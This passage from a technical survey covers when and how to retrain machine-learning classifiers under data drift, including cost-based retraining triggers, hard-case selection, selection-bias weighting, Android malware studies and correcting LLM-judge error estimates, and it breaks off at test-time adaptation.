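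Their detectors looked only at the programs' features, because labels for new malware are generally lacking. One detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of a batch and raises an alarm when the ratio of programs outside it to programs inside it changes too much. Another groups neighbouring batches into clusters and reacts when the clusters become more or less distinct. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. The results for a small neural network, with a middle setting for each detector, were:

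| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| After every batch | 96.7% | None |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Clustering | 94.8% | About 58% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | About 69% |

Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that the best drift trigger kept almost nine-tenths of the gain from retraining on every batch, with about a third of the retrainings. Retraining on every third batch would also have avoided two-thirds of the retrainings, but they didn't test a slower schedule. Their results show that most of the retrainings were unnecessary, but not whether retraining when a detector signals drift works better than retraining at fixed intervals.

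The researchers also tuned each model on the test programs, since the batches were too small for a separate tuning set. They describe the results as an upper bound. The comparison isn't quite fair, although they argue that tuning every model in the same way keeps it fair. Under constant retraining, the model for each batch was tuned on the programs it then had to classify, while the model that never changed had this advantage only in the first batch. Some of the gap between 82.5% and 96.7% is probably due to tuning.

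### Weighing the price of a retraining

Detectors react to change without taking account of what a new model costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, make that price part of the decision. They minimise

$$\alpha R+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t$$

where *R* is the number of retrainings over *T* periods and $e_t$ is the expected error rate in period *t* of the model then in use. The price α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong.

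Suppose the firm files 40,000 documents a week and a retraining costs as much as 4,000 errors. Then α is 0.1, and a retraining pays for itself once the weekly reductions in the error rate add up to 10 percentage points. That takes two weeks if retraining cuts the rate from 7% to 2%, and ten weeks if it cuts the rate by only one point.

Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If models trained in consecutive periods never differ by more than $L$ in their error rate on the same data, the best plan over $T$ periods has at most $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, where $\alpha$ is the total reduction in error rate, summed over periods, needed to justify one retraining. For ten weeks, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $L = 0.01$ (one percentage point), the limit is six. The limit is loose. In this example, the most a single retraining can achieve is a reduction of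 five points in each of six weeks (or six points in each of five), a total of 0.3. A single retraining therefore can't be worthwhile if $\alpha$ is above 0.3, but the formula rules it out only if $\alpha$ is above 0.81.

The method decides when to retrain by forecasting error rates. It fits a simple regression to the record of earlier models and predicts how a model trained in one period will perform in another, based on the two dates, the model's age and a summary of the drift. The error margins on these forecasts give a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the model. The method retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining, which guards against high-cost outcomes.

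The table gives the results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. CARA is an earlier method that also takes cost into account, and the last row shows the best plan possible with perfect knowledge of the future.

| | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
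| CARA | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| CARA, fixed schedule | 1.0 | 69% | 2.54 | 1.0 | 69% | 3.34 |
| ADWIN at the 5% level | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained once on average at both the low and the high retraining cost, which was too seldom at the low cost and too often at the high one. Over a range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh, flight delays. Some of the leads were tiny (0.1293 against 0.1294 on fake reviews), and the largest, on wildlife photographs, came from only three trials.

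The method needs a record of how several past models performed on later data. Regol and colleagues used seven earlier periods in their main experiments, and a new system won't have that much history. A regression on past performance also can't predict a shift unlike any in the record, such as the warranty claims moving to another department. The method seems better suited to gradual ageing than a drift alarm is. The firm could also replace the error rate with the daily cost from the start of this section, which includes reviews.

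### Waiting for enough data

An operator who plans to retrain after an abrupt change must still decide how long to collect new cases first. A model trained too early is unstable, but waiting keeps the old one in use longer. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test called CALIPER that estimates, without training the real model, when there are enough cases.

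CALIPER is for time series such as sensor readings, and relies on similar states being followed by similar ones. With each new reading after the alarm, it predicts that reading from the earlier ones by a small regression, in which an earlier state at distance $r_i$ from the latest known state has the weight $w_i=e^{-\theta r_i}$. At θ = 0, all earlier states count equally, and at a high θ only the nearest ones matter. CALIPER repeats the prediction for several values of θ and adds up the errors for each. It calls for retraining when two conditions hold:

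1. The total error never increases as θ rises, so closer neighbours are at least as informative as distant ones.
2. There are enough close neighbours. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, has to reach a set multiple of *d* + 1 at the highest θ, where *d* is the number of measurements in each reading. The formula gives 100 for 100 equal weights and about 1 if a single neighbour dominates.

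Fujiwara and colleagues link the first condition mathematically to how strongly the next state depends on the current one. They offer only a plausibility argument that this leads to a good retrained model, so the case for CALIPER rests on the experiments. They compared CALIPER with fixed windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 readings on motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. The best fixed size varied a lot. For one neural network, 512 readings gave the best result on the chemical plant and the worst on motion capture. On each dataset, CALIPER came close to or beat the best fixed size without separate tuning.

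The test doesn't suit the document classifier, because one letter gives little information about the next. The firm can instead train one trial model on half of its recent labelled letters and another on all of them, then compare the two on held-back letters. If the second is much better, more letters would probably help further, so the firm may do better to recalibrate and wait for more letters before retraining. Fujiwara and colleagues reject such trials for large networks on fast streams because they take too much computation, but they are practical for a firm that retrains a few times a year.

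### How far the results conflict

The studies differ in what they allowed each policy to do:

| | Schedule used for comparison | Limit or price | Data behind the triggers | Source of the alarm levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tabassum | Every year | 5 units each, no limit | Inputs, then performance | The nine test years |
| Dasari | Same budget as the triggers | 5, 10 or 20 retrainings | Errors, with immediate labels | Trials on abrupt drift |
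| Berruz Chungata and colleagues | Every batch | No limit | Inputs | The test batches |
| Regol and colleagues | A frequency chosen on past data | A range of prices | Labels, inputs or errors | Fixed at 5% or 50% |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how many times each method retrained. In the loan and malware studies, constant retraining was also more accurate than triggered retraining, but the triggers came close with far fewer retrainings. Dasari gave both methods the same number of retrainings, and the schedule did better. A slower schedule might have done as well as the triggers on loans and malware, but neither study tested one.

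The alarm levels probably explain much of the rest. In the loan and malware studies, the researchers chose them using the test results, which an operator can't do. Dasari's levels came from trials on abrupt drift and didn't work well on other streams. The error trigger's limit was so close to the normal error rate that it produced false alarms even on other streams with abrupt drift. Triggers in real use probably perform somewhere between these extremes.

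It is less clear how much labels matter. The malware detectors didn't need them, so random variation in the error rate couldn't trigger them, and malware authors change their programs in ways that show up in the inputs. The same detectors would miss the warranty letters. None of the four studies varied how late the labels arrived.

Whether Dasari's finding that per-case updates make retraining policy irrelevant holds depends mostly on the kind of model. Fujiwara and colleagues found that such updates often failed on two kinds of neural network. On motion capture, the simpler network had a mean squared error of 413 with per-case updates and about 7 with retraining timed by CALIPER. Across two networks and four datasets, per-case updates performed best only once, on car sensors. An operator with a neural network shouldn't count on Dasari's result, because a linear model can adapt to drift in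 small steps much more safely than a large network can.

All of these studies measured performance over every case, and none used a confidence threshold. The loan study's AUC, for instance, measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk of default, not how well it ranks its predictions by how likely they are to be right. For a system like the document classifier, a reasonable starting point is to recalibrate as soon as an audit sample confirms the damage and to retrain on a regular schedule, with earlier retraining allowed after a minimum wait. Dasari suggests a similar mix of scheduled and triggered retraining but has not tested it.

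## Selecting hard cases and retraining on them

An operator who decides to retrain a model has to choose the training data, and usually only a small fraction of cases have labels. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware detection, cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play Store and that an average company can review only 80 a day by hand. Khan and Sadaoui outline a general procedure that retrains the model on all the labelled cases in a recent window. Many systems instead concentrate on hard cases, which are those the current model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. Researchers call this hard-example mining if the cases already have labels, and active learning if a program chooses which cases people should label. The most common form of active learning, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases where the model's confidence is lowest.

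### Measures of hardness

Write $p_k$ for the probability that the model gives category *k*, $p_y$ for the probability of the correct category, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the two highest probabilities. Four common measures are

$$\text{loss}=-\ln p_y\qquad \text{margin}=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$$

$$\text{entropy}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\qquad \text{disagreement}=1-\max_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the share of several separately trained models that choose category *k*. A high value marks a hard case, except for the margin, where a low value does.

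Suppose the document classifier has five categories and receives four letters:

- A letter about a faulty heater gets 0.50 for complaints, 0.48 for repairs and 0.02 for orders.
- A vague letter gets 0.40 for enquiries and 0.15 for each other category.
- A warranty claim gets 0.992 for complaints and 0.002 for each other category, including repairs, where it now belongs.
- An order on an unfamiliar form gets 0.84 for orders and 0.04 for each other category.

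The classifier is right about every letter except the warranty claim. The table gives each letter's score, with its rank from hardest to easiest in brackets. The last column is based on assumed vote splits among five models of 3–2, 4–1, 5–0 and 2–2–1.

| Letter | Loss | Margin | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty heater | 0.69 (3) | 0.02 (1) | 0.78 (2) | 40% (2) |
| Vague letter | 0.92 (2) | 0.25 (2) | 1.50 (1) | 20% (3) |
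| Warranty claim | 6.21 (1) | 0.99 (4) | 0.06 (4) | 0% (4) |
| Unfamiliar form | 0.17 (4) | 0.80 (3) | 0.66 (3) | 60% (1) |

Each measure ranks a different case first. Margin selects the case whose top two categories have nearly equal probabilities, while entropy selects the one whose probability is spread over many categories. Disagreement selects the case that the models classify differently, even though the deployed model is fairly confident.

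Computing the loss requires the correct answer, so it can be used to rank labeled cases but not to choose which cases to label. The other three measures work without labels, but all three rank the warranty claim last because the classifier is confident about it and models trained on the same outdated labels make the same mistake.

With only two categories, margin and entropy rank cases in the same order, because both depend only on how far the higher probability is above one half. The choice between them therefore makes no difference in malware detection, where the categories are usually "malicious" and "benign".

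### From selection to a new model

A typical round of selection and retraining has five steps:

1. The program scores the recent unlabelled cases and picks the hardest, up to the number that people can label. Scoring each case separately can produce many near-copies, such as 50 letters on the same new form, so some methods also spread out their picks. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes one called CoreSet, which looks for a group of cases such that every other case has a selected one nearby.
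2. People label the picks.
3. The operator mixes them with older labelled cases and ordinary recent ones.
4. The operator sets weights. If the firm adds 400 new letters to 60,000 old ones, they make up only 0.7% of the training set. Counting each new letter ten times raises this to about 6%.
5. The model trains on the mixture, either from scratch or starting from its current parameters.

Selection can be efficient because a model learns little from cases it already handles well. When a neural network trains on the loss, each case pushes up the raw output for the correct category in proportion to $1-p_y$. A letter whose correct category already has a probability of 0.99 gives a push of 0.01, while the warranty claim gives a push of 0.998, about a hundred times as large.

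The model also makes more errors on hard cases. After the shift in the running example, 7% of the 8,000 accepted documents are in the wrong category, but the rate is 18% among those scoring between 0.90 and 0.97. If the firm labels 400 accepted documents, it finds about 28 errors by choosing them at random and about 72 by taking them all from that score range.

### Wrong labels and unanswerable cases

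A case can have a high loss because its label is wrong. Suppose the firm has 10,000 labelled documents, of which 1% have wrong labels, and the classifier misfiles 2%. Its output will disagree with the label on about 300 documents, and about 100 of these, a third, will have wrong labels. Retraining on all 300 would teach the model to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

Uncertainty measures have a milder form of this problem. *McNdroid* (2026), a study of Android malware from 2013 to 2025, compared apps whose labels later changed with apps whose labels stayed the same. In 2016, a model using features of the app's code had an average entropy of 0.479 on apps with changed labels and 0.340 on the others. Models using other features showed similar gaps. The gaps almost disappeared by 2023–2025, but few of the recent apps had revised labels, so those averages are less reliable.

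Other cases are hard because nobody can answer them. The model's prediction for an illegible fax will have high entropy before and after retraining, so a program that always picks the most uncertain cases may keep sending such faxes to labellers. Labellers need a "cannot tell" option, and the program should leave the cases they mark this way out of training. To find wrong labels, the firm can ask another clerk to check the 300 apparent errors, which takes far less work than checking all 10,000 documents.

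The set of hard cases can also change quickly, as Doku found with film ratings, and outsiders can plant unusual cases to influence training.

### Damage to easy cases

Retraining only on hard cases can ruin the model's performance on easy ones. In a simplified example, 900 complaints and 100 orders contain the word "refund". A model that can use only this word classifies them all as complaints and is right 90% of the time. Its errors are the 100 orders. If it is retrained on those errors alone, it learns that "refund" means an order, and its accuracy falls to 10%.

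Mixing in enough ordinary letters prevents this. If the firm adds *n* randomly chosen letters containing the word "refund", the training set will have 0.9*n* complaints and 100 + 0.1*n* orders. Complaints outnumber orders only when *n* is above 125. A more flexible model could use other words to tell the orders from the complaints, which is the purpose of training on hard cases, but it also needs examples of both. Continual-learning systems replay stored older cases for a similar reason.

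### How selection distorts confidence

A selected training set also has a different mix of cases from the stream, and the new model's confidence scores reflect the training mix. Suppose 5% of letters are legal claims, and the firm trains a model on a set in which half are. If the model gives a letter a 0.90 probability of being a legal claim, or odds of 9 to 1, the label-shift correction replaces the training set's even odds with the stream's 1 to 19:

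$$9\times\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.50/0.50}=\frac{9}{19}\approx 0.47,\qquad \frac{0.47}{1+0.47}\approx 0.32$$

So only about 32% of the letters with this score are legal claims. The model's score has to be 0.994 for the true probability to be 0.90.

The correction holds only if selection depended on the label alone, for example if the firm took every legal claim and a random one-nineteenth of the other letters. The general formula uses *s*(*x*, *y*), the probability that the program selects a case with input *x* and label *y*:

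$$\frac{P(1|x)}{P(0|x)}=\frac{P_{\text{train}}(1|x)}{P_{\text{train}}(0|x)}\times\frac{s(x,0)}{s(x,1)}$$

Uncertainty sampling doesn't use the label, so the last factor is 1. If the program selects letters that have an even chance of being legal claims, half of them will be legal claims, and a flexible model that gives them a probability of 0.50 is correct. Dividing their odds by 19 would wrongly reduce this to 0.05. A less flexible model may still do badly on the stream, because it fits the unusual letters at the expense of the others.

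Selection by loss uses both the input and the label, and it can severely distort how often each label occurs among similar inputs. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a letter a 10% chance of being a legal claim. The loss is 2.30 if the letter is a legal claim and 0.105 if it isn't. If the program selects letters in proportion to their loss, about 71% of the selected letters with this score are legal claims. For letters given a 90% chance, the share is about 29%. A new model that fitted the selected set perfectly would therefore rate the first group as more likely to be legal claims than the second.

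To undo such effects, the operator needs the probability with which the program selected each case. The program has to record this probability when it selects the case, because it can't be worked out from the labels alone.

### Weighting by selection probability

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct for selection by giving each case a weight. Their program picks cases one at a time from a pool of *N* and records $q_m$, the probability with which it chose the *m*-th case from those still unlabelled. When it has *M* labels, it multiplies the loss of the *m*-th case by

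$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

If the program picks every case uniformly at random, $q_m$ is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and all the weights are 1. Otherwise, cases it was likely to pick get less weight and unlikely ones get more. With these weights, the expected weighted average loss of a fixed model equals its average loss over the whole pool.

The method requires every unlabelled case to have some chance of selection. A program that always takes the 400 hardest gives the others no chance, and weighting cannot correct for cases it never picks. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding randomness, for example by usually picking the hardest remaining case but sometimes picking one at random.

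Weighting can greatly increase variance. Suppose the firm picks 400 documents from 10,000, taking the hardest remaining one 90% of the time and a random one 10% of the time. The roughly 360 documents picked as hardest get weights of 0.04 or less, and the roughly 40 picked at random get weights between 9.6 and 10. By the formula in the previous section, the 400 labels have an effective sample size of only about 41 for estimating the average loss.

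Choosing the probabilities more carefully reduces this imprecision. If the program picked each case with probability proportional to its loss, every weighted loss would be the same, and a single label would give the exact average for the pool. The same rule reversed the ranking above, but here the weights undo its effect. The losses are unknown before labelling, so in practice the program uses estimates. The result can be more precise than with random selection if the estimates are good, but it is less precise if they are poor.

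Farquhar and colleagues tested the weights on linear regression and on a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. Weighting improved the regression but made the network slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel out. Overfitting makes the network's loss on the training cases too low, while selecting hard cases makes the average loss too high. The weights remove only the selection bias, so the effect of overfitting is no longer offset.

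They therefore recommend weighting mainly for simple models and for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the selected cases is no longer an issue. They also expect weighting to matter less when the training data differ from later data, because the shift causes more bias than the selection does. Even perfect weights only make the selected cases represent the pool they came from, and that pool may no longer resemble the stream after further drift.

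### Uncertainty sampling for Android malware

Much of the evidence on hard-case selection under drift comes from Android malware, which changes as its developers try to avoid detection. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) used apps from 2012 to 2018, about 90% of them benign. They trained classifiers on the 2012 apps. Each month from July 2013, their program picked a fixed number of apps to label, updated the classifier, and tested it on the next month's apps.

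A classifier that was never retrained missed 38% of the malware on average. The best existing method, a linear classifier given 200 labels a month for the apps with the least certain predictions, missed 14% and raised false alarms on 0.86% of benign apps. A new method by Chen and colleagues missed 9% and raised false alarms on 0.48%. It trains a network to place similar apps close together and treats an app as uncertain if its nearest neighbours in the training data have conflicting labels.

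An ordinary neural network missed 15.9% of the malware when it continued training from its current parameters each month, compared with 19.7% when it retrained from scratch. Chen and colleagues suspect that the few newly labeled apps have too little influence when a model retrains from scratch on a dataset that also contains many old ones.

Their main comparisons don't include random selection, so they can't separate the benefit of choosing hard cases from the benefit of having any new labels. The labels were also simulated using later antivirus verdicts. A second collection, from 2019 to 2021, included only malware with more than 15 detections and benign apps with none. This left out the disputed apps, which are the most likely to have wrong labels.

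### Random selection at equal cost

*ADAPT* (2025) provides the missing comparison by giving XGBoost classifiers, which are ensembles of decision trees, 50 labels a month for either random apps or the most uncertain ones. A similar comparison covered two tasks with eleven classes of software, and its baseline apparently also used labels for randomly chosen samples. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of malware detected). For the eleven-class tasks, the score summarises performance over all the classes.

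| Collection and task | No new labels | Random labels | Labels for the most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, malicious or benign | 44.9 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| APIGraph, malicious or benign | 66.5 | 79.2 | 88.7 |
| BODMAS, eleven classes | 71.0 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| EMBER, eleven classes | 62.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

On the two Android collections, uncertainty sampling roughly doubled the gain from new labels and reduced both missed malware and false alarms. On Drebin, the classifier missed 29% of the malware instead of 48%, and false alarms fell from 0.57% to 0.14% of benign apps.

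On the eleven-class tasks, random selection did almost as well. On EMBER, random selection accounted for 15.6 of the 15.8 points gained. This may be because the EMBER model started with little training data, so it could still learn a lot from ordinary cases. On BODMAS, new labels made little difference regardless of how the program chose them.

The comparison also casts doubt on the ranking of the more elaborate methods. At 50 labels a month on APIGraph, Chen and colleagues reported an F1 score of 89.2 for their method and 77.9 for boosted decision trees with uncertainty sampling. *ADAPT* reported 86.7 for Chen and colleagues' method and 88.7 for boosted trees. Both papers searched for good settings, and Chen and colleagues note that tuning makes a big difference, so differences of this size between methods may reflect tuning as much as selection.

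Outside malware, *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) compared uncertainty sampling with random selection as temperatures changed, using the same number of labels for each. Uncertainty sampling raised the F1 score faster and to a higher final level, although random selection also improved it considerably as labels accumulated.

### Confident errors after retraining

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran a harder test in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They followed ten classifiers, and four versions of another method built on two of them, for 30 months to December 2024. Each started with 67,953 labelled apps and received 400 new labels a month, for apps chosen by uncertainty. Two antivirus detections were enough to count an app as malware, so the collection contains more disputed apps than that of Chen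 and colleagues.

All the classifiers got worse despite the new labels, losing 0.8 to 1.6 points of F1 a month. The best averaged an F1 of only 43.5. On three older collections, five of the methods mostly held steady or improved, so the decline depends heavily on the data.

Herzog and colleagues also measured what share of a month's errors fell among the apps with the highest uncertainty scores. A random choice of 400 apps would contain 11.7% of the errors on average. The 400 most uncertain apps contained between 17.2% and 30.6%, depending on the classifier and its score. The best score was therefore about 2.6 times as good as chance, but over two-thirds of the errors were outside its top 400. With only 50 labels a month, the apps selected by the best score contained 7.2% of the errors, about five times as many as a random choice would. Errors are thus much more common among the first few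 picks than among later ones, though the smaller budgets were tested in a separate set of runs.

Some scores ranked wrong predictions among the safest. One called CADE measures how far an app is from typical training apps. Among the 1% of apps closest by this measure, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, compared with about 8% over all apps. Chen and colleagues' score fell from slightly better than chance to slightly worse than chance at separating errors from correct predictions. Herzog and colleagues used it with a different training procedure from the original, so this isn't a direct test of the 2023 system.

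Retraining on uncertain cases did not make abstention reliably useful. Herzog and colleagues reset a threshold every month to send about 400 apps to people. For 9 of the 16 combinations of classifier and score, F1 was lower on the accepted apps than on all apps. For one neural network, F1 was 38.5 on all apps but 31.1 on the accepted ones, even though its confidence ranked errors better than any other's.

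These results can both hold because F1 and the selective error rate measure different things. Most apps are benign, and accepting a correct prediction on one lowers the error rate but doesn't affect F1. If the uncertain apps include much of the malware that the model detects, sending them to people can lower both the error rate and F1 on the remaining apps. The operator should decide which metric matters before choosing how to set the threshold.

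### Finding weak regions

Another approach uses old labels to find where the model is weak. In *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) mark each prediction on a labelled test set as right or wrong, then train a small decision tree to predict those marks. Each branch of the tree ends in a region of the data with a readable description, and regions where the model's accuracy is below average count as weak.

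In one example, a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year was right 87.8% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time for people who weren't living with a spouse and worked more than 84 hours a week. Overall accuracy fell to 79.3% when groups the model did poorly on became more common in new data, and rose to 88.6% when they became less common.

The program retrains if the weak regions' share of the data has grown enough, and it selects cases from the weakest regions first for people to label. Averaging the loss over similar cases makes it usable for cases without labels. It also limits the effect of wrong labels, since one bad label in a region of 100 cases changes the region's accuracy by only one percentage point.

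Dong and colleagues compared selection from weak regions with random selection, uncertainty sampling, and a method that also seeks variety. All four methods used the same number of labels and retrainings. Selection from weak regions gave the highest accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, but the set-up favoured it because its own alarms determined when all the methods retrained and how many labels they received.

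The experiments covered only covariate shift, such as training on electricity use in summer and testing in winter. Under concept drift, old labels can lead the method to the wrong regions. For example, the classifier handles warranty claims well according to the firm's old labels. Dong and colleagues also assume that the model can learn every region about equally well, so the method has no protection against illegible faxes. Their paper is inconsistent about what the model retrains on. One passage mentions only the cases it got wrong, while another adds all the newly labelled cases to the original training data, which is much less likely to harm performance on easy cases.

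A version of the method that also labels a random 20% of each batch was no more accurate in ordinary tests and needed about three times as many labels. When nearly half the kinds of case in the new data were absent from the training data, the version with random sampling did better in four of nine tests and about equally well in the rest.

### Dividing the labels

It is worth labeling some documents at random, even when hard cases are better for training, because random samples find errors that the model is confident about. Suppose the firm can label 400 of the 8,000 accepted documents a day, and it chooses the 250 with the lowest confidence and 150 at random from the other 7,750. If the classifier misfiles a hundred warranty claims a day with scores above 0.99, the 250 uncertain documents will include none of them, but the random 150 will include about two. After a month, the firm would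 have nearly 60, enough to notice the pattern and start retraining the model on the new rule.

This design also makes the selection probabilities easy to record. Each uncertain document represents only itself, and each random one represents 7,750/150, or about 52 documents. If the clerks find 60 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{60+10\times 51.7}{8{,}000}\approx 7.2\%$$

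Without the weights, the estimate would be 70/400, or 17.5%. Because only ten errors have most of the weight, one day's estimate is still rough, and the firm should pool several days. It should also keep some of the random documents out of training and use them to set the new model's threshold.

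## Using the system's own outputs as labels

In the running example, clerks can label only 400 documents a day, but the classifier gives an answer for all 10,000. An operator could use those answers as labels, or get labels from a second model. Such labels arrive immediately and take none of the clerks' time, but they can make a failing system look accurate and train it to repeat its mistakes.

### Circular calibration

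Suppose a program resets the document classifier's threshold every week and treats the classifier's top answer as correct. Every answer then matches its label, so measured accuracy is 100% at every threshold. A rule that picks the lowest threshold with a measured error rate of at most 2% will pick the lowest one available. If that is zero, the drifted classifier files all 10,000 documents a day and gets 1,200 of them wrong, compared with 560 at the old threshold of 0.90.

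Statistical safeguards don't help, because they assume that the labels are correct. With no apparent errors in 10,000 documents, the Clopper–Pearson bound puts the error rate below 0.03%. Isotonic regression turns every score into 1, and DDM never raises an alarm.

A less obvious version estimates the error rate from the confidence scores by averaging 1 minus the score over the accepted documents. For the drifted classifier, this gives 2.9%, but the true rate is 7%. The estimate is right only if the scores are calibrated on average, which is what the operator was trying to check.

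### Correcting a second model's labels

A second model, often called a judge, can at least give a different answer from the first. Suppose a judge reviews the 8,000 accepted documents, misses half of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers. It flags 280 of the 560 misfiled documents and about 74 of the other 7,440, so the measured error rate is 4.4%, while the true rate is 7%.

Write θ for the true error rate, *p* for the share of answers that the judge flags, $q_1$ for the share of wrong answers that it flags (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ for the share of right answers that it passes (its specificity). Then

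$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the firm, this gives (0.0443 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.99 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.07. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

The size of the judge's bias depends on the true error rate. At a true rate of 2%, missed errors and false flags almost cancel out, so the judge's estimate is also 2%. A firm that tested the judge only before the drift would think it accurate and would then believe the 4.4% figure.

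To use the correction, the firm has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from documents that people have labelled too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

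Here *n* is the number of documents that only the judge has assessed, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the human-labelled sample. With *n* = 8,000, people would need to label about 1,430 randomly chosen documents, about 100 of them misfiled, to get a standard error of one percentage point. If the firm can choose the mix, for example because it has a stock of typical misfiled documents from earlier audits, about 630 right and 240 wrong answers are enough.

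People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 650 random documents. The judge therefore saves work only if the firm uses the same sensitivity and specificity for at least two estimates with the chosen mix, or three with the random sample. Lee and colleagues also find that the correction beats human-only labelling only for some combinations of judge quality and true error rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable with a weaker judge, because the denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ is close to zero. If the judge caught only a tenth of the errors, a one-point mistake in the measured rate would become an 11-point mistake in the corrected rate.

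Reusing the judge's error rates also assumes that they stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated them for the language model GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption of constant error rates across all the pairs as a limitation. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the data shift, but under their formula this holds only if the shift changes how often answers are wrong and not how well the judge recognises wrong ones.

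Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption if people label a fresh random sample for each estimate. In its simplest form, it takes the error rate people find in the sample, adds the rate the judge finds in all documents, and subtracts the rate the judge finds in the sample. The firm would need about 460 human labels each time instead of 650. If the judge got worse, the estimate would become less precise but not biased.

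### Errors that the model and the judge share

Suppose the judge learned from the same old records as the classifier. After the warranty claims move to the repairs department, the judge still catches half of the ordinary errors but none of the misfiled warranty claims. At a threshold of 0.98, the true error rate rises from 1.1% to 3.4%, but the judge's corrected estimate stays at about 1%. If the judge also caught half of the warranty errors, the corrected estimate would rise to 3.4%.

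Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three judges each miss half of the errors, all three will miss a given error 12.5% of the time when their misses are independent, and 50% of the time when they always miss the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. At that correlation, averaging the verdicts of ten judges gives about as much information as averaging those of three and a half independent ones.

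Researchers disagree about whether using judges from different companies solves the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation among models from the same developer, and among models that were individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Adding a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of automated judge. The study couldn't separate the possible causes, which included similar training data and disagreement among the human raters.

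Shared errors also harm training more than random ones. If a judge mislabels 5% of complaints at random, most similar letters still have the right label, and a model can learn the correct rule from them. But if the judge always labels warranty claims as complaints, the training data contain no evidence that these claims now need a different label.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Retraining on pseudo-labels, or self-training, usually takes four steps:

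1. The current model predicts an answer for each new unlabelled case.
2. A program keeps the cases with confidence above a cut-off and discards the rest.
3. The model trains on the kept cases as if its predictions were correct.
4. The updated model labels the next batch.

Training on its own outputs can teach a model something new. Suppose a customer introduces an order form with a new layout but the same wording. The classifier recognises the form by its words, and it can learn to associate the layout with orders by training on its own correct answers. It may then recognise later forms that lack the old words.

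If the prediction is wrong, training on it makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, so the case passes the filter more easily in the next round. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

A stricter filter removes errors but also removes the cases the model could learn most from. With a cut-off of 0.90, the drifted classifier would train on 8,000 documents a day, 560 of them with wrong labels. With a cut-off of 0.97, it would train on 5,500 documents, 110 of them with wrong labels. Documents between the two cut-offs score 0.94 on average, compared with 0.985 for those above 0.97, so by the $1-p_y$ rule for training on the loss, each has about four times as much influence. The misfiled warranty claims score above 0.99, so they pass both filters.

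Self-training also raises the system's confidence whether or not its accuracy improves. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the system will therefore tend to accept more cases after each round, and the operator can only tell whether it should accept them by checking against correct labels.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, from unlabelled inputs alone. One influential method is Tent (short for test-time entropy minimisation), which Wang and colleagues published in 2021. It has no explicit pseudo-labels but pushes the model towards its own answers in much the same way. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, ran it on image classifiers as follows:

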